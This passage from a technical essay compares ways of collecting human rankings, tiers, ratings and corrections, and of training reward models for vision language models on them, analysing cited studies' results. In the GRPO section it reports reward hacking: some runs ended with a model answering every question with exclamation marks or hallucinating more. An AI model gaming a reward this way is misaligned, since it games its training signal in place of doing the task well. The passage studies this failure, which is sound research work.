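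Single words take almost no time to read, unlike answers about photographs. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports a median of 47 to 48 seconds for choosing between two text responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses to a difficult question took 419 seconds on average, and also marking passages added only 36 seconds. Annotators probably spent most of that time reading and thinking about the responses. If so, ranking four such responses might take a little over twice as long as judging two, though neither study timed rankings.

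### One model or several

A ranking of four responses can carry the maximum of 4.6 bits only if every order is equally likely, and that depends on where the responses come from. If two come from strong models and always beat the two from weak models, only four orders are possible. The ranking then carries at most 2 bits, although it still implies six pairs. A reward model could also learn to recognise the strong models' style, as it could with pairwise labels.

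Wide differences in quality are less of a problem in a benchmark, which has to cover good and bad responses. For MR²Bench-Image, Yang and colleagues took 240 prompts with images from real conversations on a public website, 80 each for general questions, safety and visual reasoning. They collected one response per prompt from each of eight models, ranging from GPT-5 to the much older LLaVA-7B, and annotators ranked all eight from best to worst. Each ranking gives 28 pairs, for a total of 6,720, but the rankings carry at most about 3,700 bits of information because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others.

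A full ranking can be reused for smaller tests. Yang and colleagues drew four of the eight responses to each prompt at random, kept their relative order, and tested whether a reward model or judge model could pick the one annotators had ranked highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-5 succeeded 87.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62.5% for the team's own reward model. GPT-5 had also written one of the eight responses to each prompt, so a preference for its own answers may have raised its score if annotators often ranked those answers first.

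Sampling all the responses from one model, as in *DT2IT-MRM*, removes most of the style clue. But it also makes the responses closer in quality, so annotators will report more ties and make more mistakes. Drawing each group at random from a large pool of models is a compromise, because no model appears in every group.

### A full order or tiers

*EDITSCORE* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditReward-Bench, a benchmark for reward models that judge edited images. For each original image and editing instruction, annotators saw five results sampled from a pool of 11 models. They ranked the results separately on following the instruction, preserving the rest of the image, and overall quality. They could put results of similar quality in the same tier.

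One example has result 3 in the top tier, 1 and 2 in the middle, and 4 and 5 at the bottom. Five results make ten pairs, which divide as follows:

- Eight have a winner: 3 over 1, 3 over 2, 3 over 4, 3 over 5, 1 over 4, 1 over 5, 2 over 4 and 2 over 5.
- Two are ties: 1 with 2, and 4 with 5.

Luo and colleagues dropped the ties, which left 3,072 pairs across the three criteria. If they had required a full ranking without ties, annotators would have had to pick winners for the two tied pairs more or less at random, and those guesses would have looked the same as clear preferences in the data.

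Tiers can also carry more information than a strict order. Five items have 120 strict orders but 541 tiered ones, so the maximum information in one ranking rises from 6.9 to 9.1 bits. Discarding the ties loses part of that information. A collector who stores the tiers can decide later how to use them.

Like a pairwise label, a ranking doesn't show whether even the best response is good. The boundary that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues had people mark would solve this. In the mug example, the annotator could rank the responses A, D, B, C and draw a line after D to show that B and C contain errors a user shouldn't see. The line has five possible positions, so it adds at most 2.3 bits of information. Drawing it probably takes only a few seconds.

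### One annotator or a discussion

For EditReward-Bench, two experts examined each group together and discussed it until they agreed on a ranking. To test this procedure, Luo and colleagues had four experts rank a set of samples alone and four pairs of experts rank the same samples after discussion. The strictest measure of agreement rose from 82.88% between individuals to 95.00% between pairs for preserving the rest of the image, and from 79.06% to 90.32% for overall quality. They attribute the gain to pairs catching details that one person easily misses, such as slight distortions in the background.

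However, the individuals had also done well by another measure, agreement with the majority vote. Their rankings matched it between 95% and 98% of the time on average, depending on the criterion, and the pairs' rankings matched it between 97% and 99.6% of the time. A discussion uses two people and takes longer than working alone, so it more than doubles the labour. That may be worthwhile for a benchmark, which is small and needs dependable labels. For training data, the same two people could instead rank different groups, or rank the same group separately. Ranking the same group separately would preserve their disagreement, whereas a discussion leaves only the consensus, which may be the view of the more confident person.

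A single annotator can also miss details in text answers, such as the green mug in B. Discussion might help there for the same reason, but the experiment covered only edited images.

### Ties in MM-RLHF

*MM-RLHF* is the largest example of humans ranking groups of responses for vision language models. Zhang and colleagues started from over 10 million examples, grouped the images by similarity and sampled across the groups. This gave them 29,997 queries, of which 23,763 were about images, 1,999 about safety and 4,235 about videos. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each image or safety query, and three models answered each video query.

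Annotators rated every response on a five-level scale for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, and noted their reasons. They then ranked all the responses to the query and explained the ranking. Eight experts checked samples and sent poor ones back to be redone. The 9,575 questions with long answers took over eight minutes each on average, or more than 1,270 hours for these questions alone.

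Zhang and colleagues also had annotators turn ties into usable training examples:

- When several responses were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct answer to serve as the winner.
- When several were equally good, annotators planted an error in one to create a loser. For a multiple-choice question, they supplied a wrong option.

If B and C tied as poor descriptions of the mugs, an annotator would write something like A, which would add a good answer to the data. Planting errors is more doubtful. If "Three blue mugs and a red one" tied with A, the annotator might change "red" to "green", and reward models can learn to recognise edited losers like this from their wording. The project would also lose the original judgement that the two were equally good unless it stored that judgement separately.

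If every group had produced a full order, the number of pairs would have been

$$25{,}762 \times 6 + 4{,}235 \times 3 = 167{,}277.$$

*MM-RLHF* contains just over 120,000 pairs, or about 72% of that number. Ties probably explain much of the difference, because only responses with different ranks count as a pair. The responses that annotators wrote or altered would have added some pairs back. The version that Yang and colleagues trained on has 16,321 groups of three to five responses. The groups of five presumably include a response that an annotator added.

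Even the full 167,277 pairs would have carried at most 129,000 bits of information, because the pairs within each group depend on one another. At eight minutes for four long responses, ranking collects more information per minute than pairwise labelling if judging one pair to the same standard takes more than about 105 seconds. It probably takes longer than that when annotators must write ratings and reasons for both responses.

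### Comparisons and single ratings

Annotators can also score each response on its own instead of comparing it with others. Scores show whether a response is good, as well as whether it is better than another. But people use scales differently, so one annotator's 3 may be another's 4.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested ratings and pairwise comparisons with the same people and paintings. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting worked in three panels of five. Each panel rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aesthetic qualities. After two days' rest, each panel compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

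| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts' whole rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is identical) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Agreement on the same 612 pairs (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total expert time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

Kendall's W was higher for comparisons partly because they provided more data. For each quality, each expert compared a painting about 24 times but rated it only once, so errors in single comparisons had more chance to cancel out. Kappa is a fairer test because it measures agreement on single pairs, with the two ratings converted into a win or a tie. It was also higher for comparisons, but by a smaller margin. A five-point scale forces many ties among 50 paintings, which may have lowered the kappa for ratings. The experts also already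 knew the paintings when they made the comparisons, which may have favored comparisons.

Ratings look better than comparisons per hour of expert time. Each expert spent about 28 minutes rating and over seven hours comparing. The averaged ratings of three experts had a correlation of 0.910 with those of their whole panel, while one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.860 with the panel's comparisons. The two correlations are measured against different references, and a test with a model's judgements suggested that far fewer comparisons would have given nearly the same ranking. Even so, the higher agreement from comparisons took about 15 times as much labour.

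The time a single judgement takes varies between studies. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing two paintings took 10.7 seconds on average and rating one took 27.3. Zhao and colleagues' experts judged five qualities each time, and their median times were 21 to 28 seconds for a pair and 12 to 46 seconds for a single painting.

These results apply only partly to text answers. People can compare two paintings at a glance, but they have to read two answers and check them against the photograph. Paintings also have no factual errors to find. Zhao and colleagues found that comparisons had the largest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception, and the smallest for colour. This suggests that comparisons would help more with judging which answer is better than with checking whether an answer contains a false statement. For that check, a simple yes or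 no may be just as consistent.

The closest evidence on text comes from *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which eight people judged how well captions matched images. Their comparisons were more consistent than their ratings and, on average, quicker. However, captions are much shorter than most answers from a vision language model, and eight people are too few to conclude much about speed.

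Ranking a group of responses probably has the same main advantage as comparing two, because annotators don't have to agree on what a score of 3 means. But none of these studies measured how well annotators agree when they rank whole groups.

### Order effects, middle ranks and fatigue

The response an annotator reads first may set the standard for the others. In Zhao and colleagues' study, individual experts chose the painting labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. If chance decided which painting was A, at least some experts favoured it for its position. A ranking has more positions, which allows more such effects. For example, the last of eight long responses may get less attention than the first. The usual remedy is to shuffle the responses separately for each annotator and record the order in which they appeared. In groups of four, the responses in each position should then average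 a rank of about 2.5. If those in the first position average 2.1, position is affecting the labels.

The middle of a ranking is less reliable than the ends. With the evenly spaced scores used earlier, an annotator orders neighbouring responses correctly 73% of the time, responses two places apart 88% of the time, and the best and worst 95% of the time. Half of the six pairs in a ranking of four are between neighbours. Zhang and colleagues point out that responses ranked third and fourth usually differ less than those ranked first and fourth, and they give the closer pairs less weight in training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a stricter policy for pairs, testing models only on strong preferences because people often failed to repeat slight ones.

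Instead of ranking all four responses, annotators can pick only the best and the worst. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving out only the middle two, which are often the hardest to compare. The maximum information falls by one bit. For larger groups, annotators can sort the responses roughly first. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which can be quicker to give, with comparisons, which are better at ordering the top few. With eight responses to a photograph, an annotator could reject the clearly bad ones and rank only the rest.

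Fatigue affects pairwise labelling too. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), people judged flaws in medical images. Comparing every pair among 50 images took 1,225 judgements, while a sorting program that chose the next pair needed only 209 on average. People spent much less time on each judgement when they had to do all 1,225, possibly because they knew how many were left. A similar program could rank a group of responses while showing the annotator only two at a time. It would need at most five comparisons for four responses and 16 for eight. But the annotator might have to reread responses, which would use up the time that a ranking is supposed to save.

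Separate pairs also make careless work easier to catch. If one person's choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, something went wrong. Zhao and colleagues' experts made such cycles in 0.10% to 4.47% of triples, compared with the 25% expected from random choices without ties. A single ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the annotator ordered the responses at random, so projects that use rankings need other checks, such as showing some groups twice.

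A collector can test most of this with a small pilot before choosing a format. Annotators judge some pairs and rank some groups of four, drawn from the same kind of photographs and responses, then repeat some of each a few days later. If a ranking takes twice as long as a pair and annotators mostly repeat their top choice but not their middle ranks, the collector might ask for only the best and worst. If a ranking takes five times as long, pairs are a better use of annotators' time.

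## Training a reward model on rankings

Ranking four responses takes an annotator more work than picking the best one, and the extra work is worth paying for only if training uses it. Developers train reward models on rankings in three main ways. They split each ranking into pairs, fit the probability of the whole order, or use only which response came first.

### Three losses for one ranking

Suppose an annotator who puts honesty first ranks three of the mug responses, from best to worst, as A, D, B. A is the short correct answer, D is "A kitchen." and B calls the red mug green. The reward model already scores them in the same order, at 2, 1 and 0.

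Splitting the ranking produces three pairwise labels, A over D, D over B and A over B. The loss is the sum of the three Bradley-Terry losses:

$$L_{\text{pairs}} = -\log\sigma(2-1)-\log\sigma(1-0)-\log\sigma(2-0) = 0.31+0.31+0.13 = 0.75.$$

In the Plackett-Luce model, which LPOI applied to altered images, the annotator picks A from all three responses, then D from the remaining two:

$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\log\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}-\log\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.41+0.31 = 0.72.$$

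The best-only loss stops after the first choice, so it is 0.41.

The three totals aren't comparable, because they add up different numbers of choices. It is more useful to look at how strongly each loss pushes each score up or down:

| Loss | Value | Push on A | Push on D | Push on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over pairs | 0.75 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.39 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.72 | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
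| Best only | 0.41 | +0.33 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

The best-only loss pushes D's score down harder than B's because D's is higher and so closer to A's, even though the annotator ranked D above B. This loss uses only the annotator's first choice, so it would still be 0.41 if the reward model had scored D and B the wrong way round, while the other two losses would each rise by 1.00.

Splitting counts the three labels as if three people had voted separately, though they came from one judgement. Plackett-Luce keeps them together, but it assumes that the annotator works down from the best response, and that the choice between D and B would be the same without A. An annotator who starts by rejecting the worst response breaks the first assumption. All three methods also leave out how large the annotator thought the gaps between responses were.

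Ties are easiest to handle when training on pairs, because the developer can drop the tied pair and keep the rest. The Plackett-Luce formula above requires a strict order, and the best-only loss requires a single winner.

Like Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce doesn't fix an absolute scale. Adding 100 to all three scores leaves the loss at 0.72.

### How much of the ranking each loss uses

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared fitting whole rankings with splitting them into pairs. They proved that both methods approach the true scores as the data grows, and that, with enough data, fitting whole rankings with Plackett-Luce is more precise for the same number of rankings. The proof assumes that annotators' rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features,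 as it is when only the last layer of the reward model is trained. In a simulation with groups of four and nine responses, fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors, and the difference was larger for nine.

Fitting whole rankings instead of splitting them into pairs probably brings only a modest gain when the rankings are short. If all the responses are equally good, a standard calculation shows that splitting needs about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision when each ranking has four responses, and about 14% more when each has nine. These figures would change if some responses were much better than others.

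Using only the winner loses far more. Fisher information measures how precisely data pins down a set of scores. When someone picks the best of $k$ equally good responses, the choice carries $1-1/k$ units in total. A full ranking of four consists of a choice from four, then from three, then from two:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}+\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2} = 1.92.$$

A single pair carries 0.5 units, so the ranking is equivalent to 3.8 pairwise labels, and the choice of its top response alone is equivalent to 1.5. Even choosing the best of a hundred responses would be equivalent to less than two pairwise labels.

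Two earlier papers reached a similar result for a different problem, where a program repeatedly asks for comparisons among a fixed set of items. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) covers how to find the best item, and *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) covers how to rank them all. In both, asking only for the winner of a larger group takes about as many questions as comparing pairs, whatever the group's size. For ranking all the items, asking for the order of the top $m$ in each group reduces the number of questions by a factor of about $m$. These results carry over only loosely to reward models, because a reward model has to score new responses.

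*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that under Plackett-Luce, a ranking of $K$ responses gives at least $K/2$ independent pairwise results (rounded down), because comparisons that share no response don't affect one another. For the four mug responses, A against B and C against D would be two such comparisons. The full ranking contains more information than these two, but less than six independent ones, even though a developer gets six records by splitting it into pairs.

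The theory is less settled for long rankings. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for limited data allows a larger error in the Plackett-Luce fit as the ranking gets longer, though they think this is due to a loose proof. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh likewise criticize several earlier analyses because their guarantees don't improve with longer feedback and sometimes get worse.

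### Keeping the pairs of one ranking together

Splitting each ranking into pairs is the older practice for language models, but it can cause overfitting if the developer doesn't keep pairs from the same ranking together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a text-only model, using rankings of four to nine responses. Each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the reward model could train on it eight separate times in one pass.

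OpenAI solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together, as a single item in the training batch. The reward model then scores each response once and reuses the score in every pair that includes it. This saves computing time, and accuracy on held-out data improved greatly. The loss is also averaged over the pairs, so a ranking of nine counts as much as a ranking of four, although it can hold four times as much information.

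Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero. This gives the scores an overall reference point but doesn't correct for scores that are generally higher on one prompt than on another.

### Scoring every response in one pass

A standard reward model reads one response at a time, even if it was trained on rankings. Yang and colleagues, in *You Only Judge Once*, built one that reads the whole group together. It works as follows:

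1. The image, the prompt and all the responses go into one long sequence, with a special marker between responses.
2. The model processes the sequence once, producing a list of 2,560 numbers for every token.
3. A small two-layer network takes the list at the last token of each response and turns it into a score.
4. Training applies the best-only loss to the scores, which is also known as cross-entropy:

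$$L = -\log\frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r_i}}.$$

With two responses, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so pairs and larger groups can go into the same training set.

Like most language models, this one processes text from left to right, so if the order is A, B, C, D, the first three responses can affect D's score, but none of the others can affect A's. Yang and colleagues shuffle the order during training so that the model doesn't learn to favour a position. But a response's score may still depend on its position and the responses before it, so scores from different groups of responses aren't necessarily comparable, even for the same photograph.

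The main advantage of joint scoring is speed, since the model processes the image or video once instead of once per response. With four responses, joint scoring was up to 3.9 times as fast for videos, which take up most of the sequence, and about twice as fast for images. Yang and colleagues tested its accuracy only on groups of up to four responses.

Their best model, trained on 436,000 samples, averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5 used as a judge. Its 92.4% score on MM-RLHF's benchmark raised this average, and its training data included preferences from the same project. On the best-of-four image test, it scored 62.5%, barely more than the 61.7% that its underlying model, Molmo2-4B, scored as a judge with no reward training.

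### Joint scoring against separate scoring

To test the design, Yang and colleagues trained joint and separate versions of two models on a 73,000-sample subset of the data. The separate versions used the Bradley-Terry loss. The results are given as percentages.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, joint | Molmo2-4B, separate | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | Qwen3-VL-4B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (pairs) | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
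| Multimodal RewardBench (pairs) | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench (pairs) | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench (pairs) | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR²Bench-Image (best of four) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| MR²Bench-Video (best of four) | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring did better than separate scoring on every test. With Qwen3-VL-4B, separate scoring did better on the three pairwise image benchmarks, while joint scoring did better on the video benchmark and both best-of-four tests.

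The two versions differ in whether the model can see the rival responses and, for groups of more than two, in the loss, so this result doesn't show that a reward model learns more from groups than from pairs. The labels explain little of the difference. Only 35.1% of samples in the full training set have more than two responses. If the subset has a similar mix, about two-thirds of its samples are pairs, which give both versions the same label. For the remaining third, the joint version learns only which response was best, not the order of the others.

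Few of the larger groups contain human rankings. MM-RLHF, which humans ranked, supplies less than 4% of the full set. VLFeedback, which GPT-4V labelled, supplies 63,448 groups of four, and the text-only dataset Nectar supplies 47,862 groups of seven.

The separate version of Molmo2-4B also looks like a weak baseline. It averages 54.0%, below the 59.7% that the same model got as a judge before any reward training. A judge sees both responses at once, so the gap is consistent with the idea that seeing competing responses helps, but it could equally mean that separate training went badly for this model.

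In the Qwen comparison, the two models may have been trained on different amounts of data. The joint model's scores on five of the six benchmarks match, to the decimal place, those of the Qwen model in Yang and colleagues' main results. That model is supposed to have been trained on all 436,000 samples. If the joint model was also trained on the full set and its rival on only 73,000 samples, the comparison would favour joint scoring.

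Yang and colleagues ran one test of training on the full ranking. They kept joint scoring on Molmo2-4B but replaced the best-only loss with Plackett-Luce, and the average fell from 64.8% to 63.8%. They suggest that learning to identify the best response works better than modelling the complete ranking.

A one-point difference is weak evidence for that. It comes entirely from VL-RewardBench, where Plackett-Luce scored 55.9% against 62.1%. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 65.4% against 65.3%. Changing the activation function in the scoring network, a minor design choice, also moved the average by about a point. The benchmarks score models on picking a winner, so they don't measure most of what a model might learn from the order of the losing responses.

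Still, the result weakens the case for paying for full rankings. In theory, the order of the losing responses should more than double the information in a ranking of four, but here it made no visible difference. The lower ranks in these datasets may be too unreliable to help, or the effect may be small because only about a third of the samples had any losers to put in order.

### An experiment on the label alone

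Yang and colleagues' results fill only half of the possible combinations of scoring method and loss:

| Molmo2-4B, average on six benchmarks | Pairs | Best only | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 54.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Joint scoring | Not tested | 64.8% | 63.8% |

The missing result for separate scoring with the best-only loss would be easy to obtain. The reward model would score four responses one at a time, and the cross-entropy loss would be computed from the four scores. Comparing the result with the 64.8% for joint scoring would show how much it helps to score the responses together, because the loss would be the same.

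Measuring the value of the label requires keeping everything else fixed. A team could take several thousand photographs, each with four responses ranked by people, and train the same reward model three times, scoring each response separately. The first version would get one random pair from each group of four, the second all four responses with only the winner marked, and the third all four in ranked order. The test set should also consist of human rankings, of responses to new photographs, and the team should measure how well each model reproduces both the top choice and the whole order. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether a one-point difference is larger than the variation between seeds.

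This would measure the value per labelled group, which favours full rankings because they take longer to label. To make the labelling time equal, the version trained on pairs should get more photographs. With the illustrative times used earlier, 55 seconds for a pair and 103 for a ranking of four, 1,000 rankings take as long as about 1,870 pairs. If the rankings still give better results at that ratio, a collector has a reason to choose them.

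### Rankings from a vision language model

The closest available equivalent to an equal-budget test is a robotics study that used a model instead of human annotators. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026), Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs trained simulated robot arms to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked images of the arms' attempts by progress, in groups of three, four or five. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used its scores to train the arms.

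In each of 182 rounds, the ranking method received four ranked groups of five, and the pairwise method received four labeled pairs. A ranking and a pair each counted as one query, although a ranking of five implies ten pairs. The table gives the final success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Feedback and loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Groups of three, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 |
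| Groups of three, split into pairs | 83 | 44 | 36 |
| Groups of four, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Groups of four, split into pairs | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Groups of five, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Groups of five, split into pairs | 89 | 47 | 7 |

On average, groups of four did slightly better than pairs, and groups of three and five did slightly worse. But results varied so much between runs that most of the differences in the table could be luck. With pairs, for example, the five door-closing robots succeeded 0%, 0%, 20%, 75% and 100% of the time. Plackett-Luce clearly beat splitting only on the button task with groups of five, and that difference was no longer significant after Katkuri and colleagues corrected for making nine comparisons. They also note that Lee and colleagues got better practical results from splitting than from Plackett-Luce with the same rankings.

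The choice of images seems to have mattered more than the loss. With one ranking of three images per round, the drawer robot succeeded 27% of the time when the images were random and 93% when they showed different stages of the task, though this comparison used only three runs. Random groups often contain images that look nearly the same, and GPT-5.6 Luna had instructions to give a complete order even when differences were subtle.

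Images of a drawer are much easier to put in order than paragraphs about a photograph, because progress has one dimension. GPT-5.6 Luna also doesn't get tired, and reading a fifth image adds little work. The study shows that a reward model can learn from listwise feedback, but it includes no human rankings, so it can't show how useful they are.

### Ranking by how much noise the image had

*SMPRO*, by Swetha, Meng and colleagues, uses no judge of any kind. A vision language model answers the same question about a clean image, a noisy copy and a very noisy copy, three times each. The method assumes that answers about the clean image are better than those about the noisy copy, which are better than those about the very noisy one, and it treats the three answers about each image as tied.

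As in DPO, the method scores each answer by how much more likely the model is to produce it than when training began, so it needs no separate reward model. A sorting procedure with soft comparisons turns the nine scores into probabilities, such as a 90% chance that a given answer belongs in the top three. Training raises the probability that each answer lands in the right tier, regardless of its order within that tier. With one good answer and one bad one, the method reduces to DPO.

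SMPRO raised the LLaVA-Bench score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision from 90.7 to 94.6. An earlier method that made a single pair from a clean and an altered image gave a score of 90.4. However, SMPRO also prompts the model to explain its reasoning, which makes the answers more varied, so the gain isn't due to the larger groups alone.

Swetha and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer to isolating the effect of the order. They trained the 0.5-billion-parameter version on nine answers in two tiers, three good and six bad, and then on nine answers in three tiers of three. The third tier raised the score on the reasoning part of MME, a general benchmark, from 238 to 254, and the score on LLaVA-Bench from 74.2 to 74.9. The model had scored 240 and 74.2 before training, so only training with three tiers improved its scores, and the gains were small. This is some evidence that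 a finer order helps when the number of answers stays the same, although it comes from one small model.

These tiers take little effort to produce, but they can be wrong. If the question is "What room is this?", an answer based on a noisy photograph may be as good as one based on the original, but SMPRO will still train the model to prefer the answer based on the original. No person checked the order, so the results aren't direct evidence about whether annotators should rank groups.

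### Group relative policy optimization

Rankings also matter after the reward model is trained, because group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, compares responses within a group. The vision language model writes several responses to the same image and prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. GRPO uses this average in place of the separate network that older methods usually train to estimate the expected score.

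Suppose the mug responses A, D, B and C get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the differences are

$$+1.5,\quad +0.5,\quad -0.5,\quad -1.5.$$

Training raises the probability of A and, to a lesser extent, of D. Scores of 102, 101, 100 and 99 would have the same effect, so the lack of an absolute scale does no harm here. But for the same reason, if all four responses contained errors, training would still make the least bad ones more probable.

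Ranking mistakes directly harm training. If the reward model scored C at 2 and A at −1 because of the detail about the kettle, the model being trained would learn to invent such details. The usual version of GRPO also divides the differences between scores by their spread within the group, so scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 produce the same updates as 2, 1, 0 and −1. Tiny and possibly random differences then affect training as much as large ones. The reward model therefore has to order close responses correctly, and the responses in a group are usually closer than those in a benchmark because they all come from one model.

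Yang and colleagues trained Molmo2-4B with GRPO for 500 steps, using groups of four responses to open-ended prompts. They compared their joint reward model with one that scores responses separately.

| Benchmark | Before GRPO | Joint reward model | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision (win rate) | 54.6% | 60.2% | 55.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 92.4 | 97.0 | 91.6 |
| MMHal-Bench (out of six) | 3.98 | 4.25 | 4.17 |

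The joint reward model improved open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4, while results on 24 standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to comparing responses directly instead of scoring each one in isolation. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, which makes the scores relative even when responses are scored separately.

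The training settings also differed. The joint run used a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight of 0.05 on the penalty for drifting from the original model. None of Yang and colleagues' four runs with the separate reward model used that combination. Three used half that learning rate and a penalty weight of 0.02, and the fourth used a much smaller learning rate and a penalty weight of 0.5. The table shows the most stable of the four, which updated only a small set of added weights, while the joint run updated the whole language model.

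Two of the runs with the weak penalty ended in reward hacking, in which a model finds responses that score well without being good. In one, the model answered every question with a string of exclamation marks. In the other, the share of hallucinated responses rose from 39.6% to 52.1%.

Zhu and colleagues' theory suggests why this can happen with any kind of preference data. They prove, for rankings as well as pairs, that choosing the response with the highest learned score can fail even with a great many comparisons if the data barely covers some possible responses. Annotators presumably never ranked a string of exclamation marks, so nothing in the data trained the reward model to give it a low score. A penalty for drift helps by keeping the model near the kinds of responses that people did compare. A run that used the separate reward model with the joint run's penalty, learning rate and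 choice of weights would show how much of the instability came from those settings.

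## Asking annotators for corrections, criteria and reasons

Ranking a group of responses collects more information from an annotator by adding responses. The alternative is to ask for more detail about a response the annotator has already read. Annotators can correct the false words, judge each quality separately, or explain their choice. Developers have trained models on all three kinds of feedback.

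### Correcting the false words

For *RLHF-V*, in 2023, Yu and colleagues had a vision language model called Muffin answer about 1,400 prompts. Annotators rewrote only what the image didn't support, changing an average of 2.65 passages per response. Each corrected response was then paired with the original and labeled as the better of the two. In response B, which calls the red mug green, an annotator would change only "green" to "red", so the training pair would contain the right answer.

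Ordinary DPO scores a response by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, and every token counts equally. Yu and colleagues gave the corrected passages extra weight. In place of $\log\pi(y|x)$ they used

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unchanged}}\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{corrected}}\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $\gamma$ is 5. The divisor $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, and it stops longer responses from getting larger totals. If each of B's 23 words were one token, "green" would have 5/27 of the weight, or 19%, instead of 4%.

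The weighting has less effect than these percentages suggest. The two versions of B differ only in the last word, so the model gives the first 22 words the same probabilities in both, and these cancel when DPO subtracts one score from the other. Whatever the weights, only the probabilities of "red" and "green" affect the difference. The weights matter more when text follows the correction, because the model then predicts the later words from different preceding text. In Yu and colleagues' human evaluation, 57.5% of responses contained hallucinations after ordinary DPO on the corrections and 55.5% after the weighted version, a difference of three responses out of 146.

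### 1,400 corrections against 10,000 preferences

Yu and colleagues reported a 34.8% fall in hallucination and better results than LLaVA-RLHF achieved with 10,000 preferences. The 34.8% is a relative fall and covers only hallucinated objects, which appeared in 33.6% of Muffin's responses before training and 21.9% after. The rate for hallucinations of every type fell by about a quarter, from 74.7% to 55.5%, while LLaVA-RLHF's rate was 72.6%.

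This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections. LLaVA-RLHF started from a different model, and Sun and colleagues trained it with a reward model and reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a set of human-labelled questions and short answers about images. That step alone accounted for half of the total improvement, lowering the overall rate to 65.1%. It didn't reduce hallucinated objects, though, so the drop in those probably came from the corrections.

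A fairer test used the same model and replaced the corrections with 2,200 preferences about hallucination from LLaVA-RLHF. Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucination about as much as training on these preferences. At that rate, corrections save annotator time if each takes less than 11 times as long as a preference, or about ten minutes if a preference takes 55 seconds. Yu and colleagues don't report how long a correction takes, but fixing two or three passages in a 64-word response shouldn't take ten minutes.

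Even this test favoured the corrections, because annotators had corrected Muffin's own mistakes, while the LLaVA-RLHF preferences compared responses from another model. When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on the corrections to Muffin's responses, the share of responses with hallucinations fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

The corrections seemed to teach Muffin not to invent objects that are common in a scene. Response C, for example, may mention a kettle because kitchens often have one. For ten common objects in each of four scenes, including kitchens and streets, Yu and colleagues compared how often models invented the objects in images of that scene with how often they did so across all images. The rate in the scene was higher by 1.7 points for their model, 5.0 for GPT-4V and 5.2 for LLaVA-RLHF. But correcting false words doesn't teach a model to mention what it left out, and Muffin's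 score for detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench fell from 79.7 to 75.3.

### Whose mistakes the annotators correct

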